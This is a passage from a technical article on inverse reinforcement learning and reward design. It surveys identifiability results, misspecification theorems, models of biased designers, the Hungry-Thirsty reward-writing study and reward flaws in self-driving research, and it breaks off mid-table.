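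The pairs in the table come very close to this minimum. A program for the behaviour needs only a few more lines to become a planner that ignores its reward, or a reward for doing whatever the person does. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair from its reverse, because the descriptions of someone who pursues R and someone who pursues −R backwards differ by only two minus signs.

The intended pair is probably longer than these, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include the size of biases like this, which can't be learned from her purchases alone. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that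 the intended pair is longer as a conjecture. They point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for identifying them. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the intended pair is a single symbol.

Economists know a version of the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial estimate of a person's rewards, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often she takes it. The estimate fits her behaviour perfectly, but rewards that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

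Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or a roughly rational act. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

### Two designers behind one written reward

When a designer writes a reward, the planner is whatever leads her from her true reward to the proxy. Inverse reward design makes the probability of a proxy proportional to exp(β w\* · φ̃). This probability stays the same if β and w\* both change sign, so a designer who wants the opposite and reliably writes the worst possible reward for getting it fits the evidence equally well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exclude her by assuming that β is positive, a normative assumption that few people would object to.

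Short-sightedness is a more realistic mistake, and it causes more trouble. In the training garden from the lava example, the direct route takes 2 steps, one of them on grass, and the detour takes 4. Suppose a short-sighted designer judges a reward by only the first two steps of each run. The table compares her with a competent designer who dislikes grass more than she does, with β = 1 for both.

| Designer | Apparent score for going round | Apparent score for crossing | Chance that she sends the robot round | Better route over the whole run |
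|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, grass penalty 3 | −4 | −5 | 73% | Round |
| Short-sighted, grass penalty 1 | −2 | −3 | 73% | Across |

Both designers are equally likely to write this proxy, but it serves only the first one well. Real reward designers are short-sighted in a related way, as the next section describes.

A second garden can distinguish these two designers. If the way round takes 8 steps, the competent designer sends the robot round only 5 percent of the time, while the short-sighted one still does 73 percent of the time. But this works only if the robot considers the short-sighted designer as a possibility. If it considers only competent designers, a penalty of 7 explains her choice in the second garden just as well as a penalty of 3 does in the first. No number of gardens would rule out the designer with both signs reversed.

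### Which errors in the model do harm

Any model of people that a robot uses will be somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how wrong such a model can be before the robot infers the wrong reward. In their analysis, the robot has unlimited data and picks a reward that explains the person's behaviour under its own model.

One of their theorems concerns a robot that assumes the probability of a person taking an action is proportional to exp(β × the action's long-run value). The environment has finitely many states and actions, the robot knows how the environment works and how much the person discounts later rewards, and she takes every action at least occasionally. The inferred reward then has the same optimal behaviour as the true one, whatever the true one is, if and only if the actions she takes most often in each state are exactly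 the optimal ones.

Suppose a person takes the best of three routes 40 percent of the time and the others 35 and 25 percent. The robot will still identify the best route, even if its formula for how she makes mistakes is quite wrong. But if a habit makes a worse route her most common choice, at 45 percent, the robot will conclude that she prefers it. The theorem holds even for large biases, as long as they never make a worse action the most common.

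The robot may also need to rank the routes that aren't optimal, for example if the best one is blocked. This requires more of the model:

| Error in the exponential model | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong β | None on how it ranks behaviour |
| Wrong pattern of mistakes, with optimal actions still the most common | Right optimal behaviour, but possibly a wrong ranking of the rest |
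| A worse action is the most common | Possibly wrong optimal behaviour |
| Wrong discount rate or wrong rules for the environment | No guarantee, even of optimal behaviour |

A robot that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no margin at all, since Skalse and Abate found no error that this model tolerates.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slightly wrong discount rate may not give even roughly the right behaviour, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. On their scale, the distance between two rewards is 0 when both rank all behaviour alike and 1 when the rankings are opposite. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. The same holds for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

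Large rewards and penalties that almost cancel can produce this effect. Suppose a person gains 99,000 points now and loses 100,000 one step later. If she values a point one step later at 0.99 of a point now, the total is zero and she is indifferent. A robot that assumes 0.98 calculates a gain of 1,000 points, so her indifference seems to contradict her true reward. Few real tasks probably have rewards like this. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the bad cases, but the restricted set still has to contain the true reward.

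They also proved that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. A person who barely prefers one route may take it 50.1 percent of the time, and a small error changes this to 49.9 percent. The mistake matters little to her, but it counts as the largest possible error under the distance measure, which doesn't depend on the strength of preferences. The theorem is therefore less alarming when a robot will work in the same environment than when it will use the inferred reward elsewhere. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish copying a person's behaviour, where a wrong reward may do no harm, from finding out what she wants.

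*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives guarantees for new environments that still hold when the expert is slightly biased, but only if a single reward close to the true one explains her behaviour in every available environment. The short-sighted designer doesn't meet this condition, because she behaves like a competent designer whose penalty is 3 in one garden and 7 in the other.

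### Biases that make behaviour more informative

A person's bias can help a robot infer what she wants if the robot has the right model of that bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, too confident of controlling chance events, or irrational in other ways. They created each bias by changing one part of the standard calculation a perfect planner uses to value an action. The robot then inferred the person's reward from her behaviour in small random environments. When the robot had the right model, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

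Their driving simulation shows how this happens. A car has to merge into traffic, and the driver has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four, so her behaviour gives the robot almost no information about which reward she has. A driver who plans three steps ahead tries to overtake by going off the road if she cares enough about speed, so her behaviour provides about 1 of the 2 bits needed to tell the four rewards apart.

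Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A designer who never errs would send the robot round the lawn whether her grass penalty was 3 or 50. With β = 1, she would get it wrong 27 percent of the time if the penalty was 3 and almost never if it was 50. But the robot would have to see many of her rewards to measure that rate, and in inverse reward design it often has only one.

The same biases can mislead a robot that models them wrongly. Suppose a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes her mistakes are random would conclude that she values the two about equally. In the simulations, treating biased people as noisy was sometimes worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. But in many cases the robot did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength.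 It also did better when it modelled one kind of short-sightedness as another.

Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in their study and gave each a single known bias. They explain that real people have many biases at once, and that nobody can check an inference about a real person without knowing her true reward.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A robot that doesn't recognize this mistake might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

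Shah et al. (2019) tried to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah et al. made two. The first is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. For the second, they tried two alternatives, either that the robot is given the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

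In the first version, a neural network learns the planner from the tasks with known rewards, and the robot uses that planner to infer the rewards in the other tasks. In the second, the network starts by imitating an optimal planner, then adjusts its planner and its estimates of the rewards together. The researchers tested both versions on simulated people in grids with seven reward squares. The scores below are the true reward a robot earned by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

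| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume random mistakes | Learn from known rewards | Learn, starting from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident, with random mistakes | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average over all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning was better on average, though not for every type of person. The results in the last column depended on starting from the assumption that the person was near-optimal. Without it, the average fell to 2.6 percent. The neural network was also a poor planner. When the person was optimal, a robot with an exact planner earned 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for the version that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

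Later work has largely removed the engineering problem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a model of the planner. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark and worked on simulated robot-arm tasks with very poor demonstrations. They proved that, with enough data, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour, provided that people behave the same way when it is deployed as they did in the training data.

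The method still needs examples in which somebody knows the true reward. Researchers could assign people goals and record the rewards they write, much as Ratner and colleagues showed their participants which path to aim for. This would show how designers err when someone else has set the objective, but they may err differently when the objective is their own, especially if they haven't fully worked it out.

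### Christiano's objection

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. Even with these, he considers it a wide-open problem to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

His reason is that a more accurate model of a person only helps a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine has to identify and discard her mistakes. He writes of the model that makes this distinction: "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Such a model can't be judged by how accurately it predicts behaviour, because that behaviour includes the mistakes. He thinks writing down how people depart from their goals is probably as hard as describing all of human behaviour, and that cognitive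 science might even find that the question has no clear answer.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Most of the experiments on inverse reward design use the easier, narrow kind of task. When the task is to cross a garden, for example, the designer can watch the whole run.

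### Assumptions, further evidence and caution

One reply is that some assumptions about people are reasonable, and stronger ones let the robot infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning a task. If the robot assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, it can infer which action she likes best in each state, but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If it also assumes that she follows the exponential rule, the paper gives a limit on the error in the inferred reward, which depends on how often she visits each state. But the paper points out that this rule isn't realistic for a learner, because she would need to know the value of every action to follow it exactly.

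Adding new kinds of evidence, rather than more of the same kind, can also narrow the options. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce identical records of a person's behaviour but in which she prefers different actions. Any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the records are. Reliable statements of what she prefers, experiments, or justified limits on which worlds are possible can distinguish the two worlds.

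In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out what experiments can add to observation. A user repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed with some unknown probability, and an observer sees only her choices. Suppose she mistakes half of her failures for successes. If her two options succeed 60 and 20 percent of the time, she perceives success rates of 80 and 60 percent. Her choices then look exactly like those of an unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates, so the observer cannot tell the two users apart, however many choices he sees.

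The observer can do better if the user's bias depends on what she already believes. Someone with confirmation bias discounts failures of an option she trusts. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, but a biased user keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues proved that a limited number of forced failures can identify the biased user as reliably as the observer likes, provided she is confident enough at the start. The same test can fail if the user's misperception is fixed. One could test reward designers similarly by showing them runs in which their reward fails and checking whether they revise it, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

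A third reply is that the robot can be cautious, because it doesn't always need to know the full reward. In the introduction's second garden, any grass penalty above 10 makes the long way round the better choice, so a robot that has narrowed the penalty to between 30 and 50 doesn't need to narrow it further. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a more general result, that some predictions about new conditions hold even when the data leave the reward uncertain. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that when a person's preference is unclear, the machine should protect her ability to decide for herself, even if this satisfies her preferences less well.

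Worst-case planning still needs some limits on what the person might want. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that if the possible rewards have no bounds, then in some problems every course of action has infinite worst-case regret. If unfamiliar terrain could be worth any amount, positive or negative, there is no limit to the possible loss from either crossing it or avoiding it.

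The robot also needs information about the reward's sign. Suppose it scores each route against a reference, as in Lavaland, but can't rule out the negative of any candidate reward. A route that beats the reference by 5 points under one reward then falls 5 points short under its negative, so no route has a worst case better than the reference. The robot will therefore always follow the reference, so someone must have chosen one that is acceptable in the new situation.

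## The Hungry Thirsty study: thirty experts write a reward

Researchers usually simulate biased people because they don't know a real person's true reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by telling 30 people trained in reinforcement learning exactly what an agent should achieve, then asking each to write a reward for it. Any failure therefore came from how the participants expressed the objective. In the hardest version of a very small task, 16 of the 30 rewards failed.

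### How designers usually work

The researchers also surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two US universities who had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 (92 percent) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. When asked how they judged the reward, 18 said they watched the agent after training, 15 plotted a performance measure and only two scored example runs.

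Some of their answers show why a written reward can be hard to interpret. Thirteen had changed a reward because the agent had stopped improving, so the change may have been meant to help the agent learn rather than to state the aim more accurately. Fifteen had started from a reward someone else had written. Inverse reward design would treat a borrowed reward as evidence of what the borrower wants, although parts of it may reflect the original writer's task.

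### Four numbers for food and water

The study used a version of Hungry-Thirsty, the grid in which Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for the best reward. As before, food and water are in different corners, the agent can't eat while thirsty, and its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It has 200 steps, and at each one it can move, eat or drink. Eating ends its hunger for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then has a 10 percent chance of returning at each step.

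A reward in this task is a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the stated measure with the rewards written by two participants, P23 and P25.

| State | Stated measure | P23 | P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ninety-seven percent of participants added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the stated measure alone. Similarly, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a study of a simulated lunar lander, 10 of 11 participants chose dense rewards, which give feedback throughout a run, over sparse ones.

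### An hour in the notebook

The participants came from four US universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. To count as experts, they had to have research experience with reinforcement learning or have passed a course that covered it in depth. The results may therefore apply less well to engineers with years of practice.

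Participants received $40 for a one-hour session. They used a programming notebook to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and described their thinking aloud as they worked. They had to train at least three agents, though they could train the same one three times. During training, the notebook plotted the stated measure, the total under the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time.

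After 55 minutes, participants submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. The researchers promised to train an agent with each submission and to pay a $10 bonus to those whose agents finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

### Valid up close, invalid far apart

A reward is valid if its optimal behaviour is also optimal for the stated task. To check this, the researchers computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. They then compared its score with that of an agent following the stated measure.

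| Grid | Valid with food and water closest | Valid with food and water farthest apart |
|---|---|---|
| Six by six | 10 of 12 (5 steps) | 4 of 12 (16 steps) |
| Four by four | 15 of 18 (3 steps) | 10 of 18 (9 steps) |
| Total | 25 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The main text therefore implies that five rewards failed even in the easy case, but the number is six in an appendix. A reward fails the test if it leads to anything short of the best behaviour, whether the agent misses a few meals or starves, so the counts don't measure how much food the agents lost.

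### Why the agent stays at the water

Most participants (83 percent) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state is. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. But a reinforcement learning algorithm adds up reward over time. Under P25's reward, an agent that drinks over and over collects 0.3 points per step, or 60 points in 200 steps.

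Fetching food yields much less reward when the food is nine steps away. The agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty on each step, so it arrives able to eat on only 39 percent of its trips. Otherwise it has to turn back, losing a point per step while it is hungry and thirsty. Over 200 steps, an agent that keeps trying would average about −17 points. Booth and colleagues confirm that the optimal behaviour under P25's reward is to drink indefinitely.

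P23's reward works when the food is close to the water but fails when it is far away. Staying at the water earns 100 points wherever the food is. Fetching food earns about 124 points if it is three steps away, but only 77 if it is nine steps away.

The distance matters for any reward of this kind. Suppose a designer gives 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry, nothing when it is both hungry and thirsty, and a bonus when it is hungry but not thirsty. The table gives the largest bonus for which fetching food still earns more than staying at the water. The figures are long-run averages for an agent that turns back as soon as it gets thirsty.

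| Steps between food and water | Trips on which the agent arrives able to eat | Largest safe bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.57 |
| 9 | 39% | 0.37 |
| 16 | 19% | 0.17 |

A designer who tries a bonus of 0.5 with food and water close together will see the agent eat well, but in the harder layouts the same bonus keeps the agent at the water.

About 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go" because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But P23 submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state.

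Making the number zero or negative isn't enough to fix the problem, either, because the best behaviour depends on the size of the differences between the numbers. Knox points out in his slides that when all runs have the same length, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If P23 had subtracted 0.5 from all four numbers, the agent would get zero reward at the water, but with food nine steps away it would still do best to stay there.

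### An older finding about trainers

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had found a similar problem among people who trained agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment. As a result, an agent can often get more reward by going in circles, like the bicycle in the introduction, than by finishing the task.

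Knox and Stone tested this with a simulated car that has to reach the top of a hill. They fitted a model to the feedback of each of 19 trainers and had an agent learn from it. When the agent counted future reward in full, it had the worst possible performance under all 19 models. Agents that counted only immediate reward did much better, because the trainers judged each action as it happened. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* likewise reports two experiments in which people's feedback fitted a model of feedback as comments on actions better than a model of feedback as reward for a learner that maximises its total.

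Making the agent short-sighted wouldn't fix the faulty rewards in Hungry-Thirsty. The four reward values don't depend on the agent's position, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward gains nothing by starting to walk towards the food. Knox and Stone also got better results by turning tasks that end at a goal into continuing ones, but that change doesn't apply to Hungry-Thirsty, which has no goal that ends a run early.

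Knox asks in his slides whether the word "reward" misleads designers. In everyday use, people reward something because it is good, and most participants chose their numbers that way.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting, which here means tailoring a reward so closely to one learning algorithm or its settings that it works worse with others. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The researchers trained new agents on all of these rewards with three algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C) at standard settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if one of their earlier rewards beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. Training lasted 5,000 runs, so this threshold equals an average difference of four fed steps per run.

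Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68 percent) had passed over a better reward by this measure. In an extreme case, one of P20's earlier rewards led to about 28 fed steps per run with DDQN, while the submitted one led to about one fed step in every five runs.

The 68 percent figure counts a reward as overfitted even if it lost with only one of the three algorithms. When the researchers averaged the results over all three, 11 of 24 participants (46 percent) had overfitted. Both tests ignored the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen, although the bonus depended on them, so some participants may have submitted the best reward for their own setup. The result is better evidence that rewards transfer poorly between algorithms than that the participants chose badly.

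The researchers also tested this in a larger set of simulations without human designers. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards using the Q-learning algorithm, varying the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. They then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had tried and that were valid in the easy layout. In each case, they ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate during training and checked whether the ranking stayed the same.

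| What changed | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at the first setting also beats it at the second about 54 percent of the time.

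Not all of this is overfitting. Changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best under a reward, so the two agents may be solving different problems. The rankings are also based on ten agents per reward, and chance differences between agents lower the correlation. But when the researchers retrained agents 1,000 times on the rewards whose results had changed most between settings, the differences persisted.

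Rewards close to the stated measure transferred comparatively well. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was the stated measure on a different scale, giving −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it wasn't, regardless of thirst. In the 1,000 repeat trials, this reward did at least as well at the other two discount factors as the rewards that had originally ranked first there. With PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the stated measure itself. Another reward did better at the higher learning rate, but participants would often have lost little by using the stated measure.

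### What a designer learns from one trained agent

A designer who watches a single trained agent can easily misjudge her reward. One of the 107 rewards led to about 46 fed steps per run with DDQN and almost none with A2C. A designer who tested it only with A2C would probably have discarded it, although nothing was wrong with it in the easy layout.

Watching agents succeed can also mislead a designer. The notebook placed food and water at random for each new agent, and four of the 12 possible layouts put them in opposite corners. If every layout is equally likely, a designer who trained three agents had a 30 percent chance of seeing none of those four. She could then submit a reward like P23's after watching only successful agents.

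This also affects inverse reward design, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a nearly optimal agent. In practice, she may have kept a reward because of how a half-trained agent behaved under it. A robot that computes the optimal behaviour under that reward would then infer that she chose behaviour she never saw.

Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define two reward functions, one to state the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. Knox similarly advises keeping shaping in a separate function. A robot could then infer the designer's aims from the first function and ignore the hints in the second.

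### Two readings for inverse reward design

Booth and colleagues see their results as supporting inverse reward design. Many of the rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones, as one would expect if a written reward is evidence about the designer's aim and not a complete statement of it. A robot that took P23's reward literally would stay at the water whenever the food was far away, but one that relied on it only for short distances could act cautiously at longer ones.

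This reading depends on which layouts count as the training environment. If only the easy ones do, 25 of the 30 rewards worked in training. But the instructions said that the food and water would be in random corners, so participants knew when they wrote their rewards that any layout could occur. If all 12 layouts count, at least 16 rewards failed in the training environment, where inverse reward design assumes that the proxy leads to good behaviour. A robot would need information about which layouts its designer had watched and which ones she had been told about.

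The five or six rewards that failed even in the easy layout are a smaller problem, because the model allows for occasional mistakes. The shared reason behind so many participants' mistakes is a more serious problem, because the model assumes that errors are random and rarer when more is at stake. These participants ranked states by how good they are, which biased their rewards towards keeping the agent at the water, where it gets no food at all.

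Booth and colleagues recognise this, and suggest studying designers' systematic errors and building a better method on top of inverse reward design. Their study supports the idea that robots shouldn't take written rewards literally, but it counts against the usual assumption about how those rewards go wrong.

### What a robot would infer from P25's reward

Suppose a robot doesn't know whether P25 wants the agent fed or not thirsty, and starts by giving the two possibilities equal probability. The training layout puts food and water nine steps apart, and the designer could have written either P25's reward or the stated measure. The agent stays at the water under P25's reward, but under the stated measure it goes for food and averages about 45 fed steps and 117 steps without thirst.

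| What the designer wants | Value of writing P25's reward | Value of writing the stated measure | Probability of writing P25's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without hunger | 0 | 45 | 9% |
| Steps without thirst | 200 | 117 | 98% |

The last column uses a rationality parameter of 0.05, which assumes a fairly careless designer. Even so, the robot assigns a 91 percent probability to the designer wanting the agent to avoid thirst. If the designer writes the same reward for a second layout like this one, the probability rises to 99 percent. With a rationality parameter of 1, the robot would be almost certain after the first layout.

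Risk-averse planning doesn't help much here, because most of the rewards the robot considers plausible favour staying at the water. In Lavaland, the robot was unsure about lava because its designer had never tested with it. Here the robot has evidence about food and water, but interprets that evidence with the wrong model of the designer.

### Treating the designer as short-sighted

The robot could instead assume that designers give each state a number according to how good it is on its own. In a simple version, the probability that a designer writes a given reward grows exponentially with the sum of its numbers over the states the designer likes. P25's numbers sum to 0.65 over the two states without hunger and to 1.3 over the two without thirst. If the set of rewards the designer could have written treats food and water alike, the probability that the designer wants to avoid thirst is e^1.3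 / (e^1.3 + e^0.65), or 66 percent.

For P23, both sums are 1.5, so the robot assigns the two aims equal probability. In the same layout, the standard model would have assigned a 91 percent probability to avoiding thirst, because P23's reward also keeps the agent at the water. With the short-sighted model, the robot is uncertain instead of confidently wrong, which would give it a reason to ask.

It still doesn't recover the task from P25's reward, because P25 actually ranked avoiding thirst above avoiding hunger. P25 may have done so because a thirsty agent can't eat, in which case the ranking was a hint about how to get food. To interpret it correctly, the robot would also have to account for designers mixing such hints into their rewards.

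Relying on the numbers themselves also has a drawback. One participant, P28, gave a state "some arbitrary small value". In ordinary inverse reward design, an arbitrary number matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour, but under the short-sighted model it would count as a judgement about that state.

Chan and colleagues found that a robot often gains from modelling roughly the right type of bias, but their simulated people gave demonstrations instead of writing rewards. The bias of these simulated people was that they planned only a few steps ahead. The participants in Hungry-Thirsty, by contrast, may have understood how an agent should get food and still have chosen reward values that don't lead it to do so.

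For this reason, asking the designer about behaviour might work better than using a more elaborate model. In active inverse reward design, the robot asks the designer to choose between rewards. If it offered P25 one that leads to eating and one that leads only to drinking, P25 would presumably pick the first, having been given the aim in the instructions. The answer would be less reliable if the designer hadn't decided what she wanted.

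### Later studies

Other researchers have since reused the participants' rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), for example, used them to test a tool for checking rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) studied a related question in people without AI expertise. In their main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They then specified the behaviour in two ways, as a reward that should produce it and as a goal, meaning a list of facts that should be true at the end.

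Forty-seven percent of the rewards were correct, compared with 18 percent of the goals. People often listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase. In each of two variants of the study, 67 percent of the rewards were correct. The share of correct goals was 73 percent in one variant and 67 percent in the other. Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are better at writing rewards than researchers generally assume.

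These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from Hungry-Thirsty, because nothing in the tasks happened by chance and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, so there was no equivalent of staying at the water. People still made many mistakes. They also tended to write more than they needed, as the experts had done with shaping. In the main study, 36 percent of all the rewards were correct but had more non-zero numbers than necessary.

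Another 15 people saw a finished reward and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 91 percent of the time. Choosing among three videos is easier than writing a reward, but the result suggests that designers could catch some mistakes by predicting an agent's behaviour before training it. Rani and colleagues' tasks don't show whether people would also predict that an agent will stay at the water.

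## Driving and lunar landing: does the reward rank behaviour as people do?

Booth and colleagues could check whether their participants' rewards were valid because they had set the objective themselves. Nobody has written down the true reward for driving a car, but people can often judge which of two trajectories is better. A written reward also ranks any two trajectories, by their totals. If everyone agrees that one drive is better than another but the reward gives the worse one a higher total, the reward contains a mistake, whatever the true reward is.

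In his slides, Knox illustrates this with a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 point for crashing, for a total of 3. A car that stays parked gets 0, so under this reward the crash is the better outcome.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

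They developed eight checks. Failing any of the first four in the table shows a fault in the reward, while failing one of the others is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best behaviour unchanged |
| Preference order | People agree which trajectory is better, but the other has the higher total |
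| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than not driving at a crash rate people would reject |
| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | An outcome people care about has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve an agent's performance |
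| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem |

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, such as rewards that encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight or overtake. These hints can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping explicitly separated these hints from the outcomes the designers wanted.

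Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had designed the rewards in their papers by trial and error, adjusting the weights or terms until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues accept this practice in two cases. A designer may tune a separate shaping reward, or she may correct the main reward because watching the agent has changed her view of good performance.

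Trial and error probably also affects which faults remain in a published reward. The review found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because designers had noticed such loopholes in trained agents and removed them. A designer is less likely to notice that her reward ranks two drives in the wrong order if her trained agent produces neither.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To look for such faults, Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the total for one in which the car never moves. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards; in the tenth paper's task, collisions appeared to be impossible. Under seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher total.

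One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the papers used. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It takes away up to 2 points for being in the other lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which is as much as the car earns for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that reaches 60 km/h on a 1 km route, then swerves into the other lane and crashes halfway, gets 500 + 3 − 2 points, or about 501, while a parked car gets 0.

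Another reward subtracts 10 points for a collision but gives 1 point per time step at top speed. If there are 30 steps per second, as Knox and colleagues assumed, a third of a second at top speed makes up for a crash. As in Hungry-Thirsty, small rewards add up to a total the designer may not have expected.

A reward that fails this test can still lead to good behaviour if the agent learns well enough. Under the CARLA reward, a car that completes the route safely gets 1,003 points, more than it would get by crashing or staying parked. The fault matters when a safe arrival isn't certain, for example on an icy road. The validity test in Hungry-Thirsty would not detect the fault in a simulator where the car can always arrive safely, because that test covers only the best available behaviour.

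### How often the car may crash

Two rewards rank crashing below staying still. One, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that never moves reaches the 20-second time limit.

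| Drive | Time steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 |
| Never moves | 100 | −1 |
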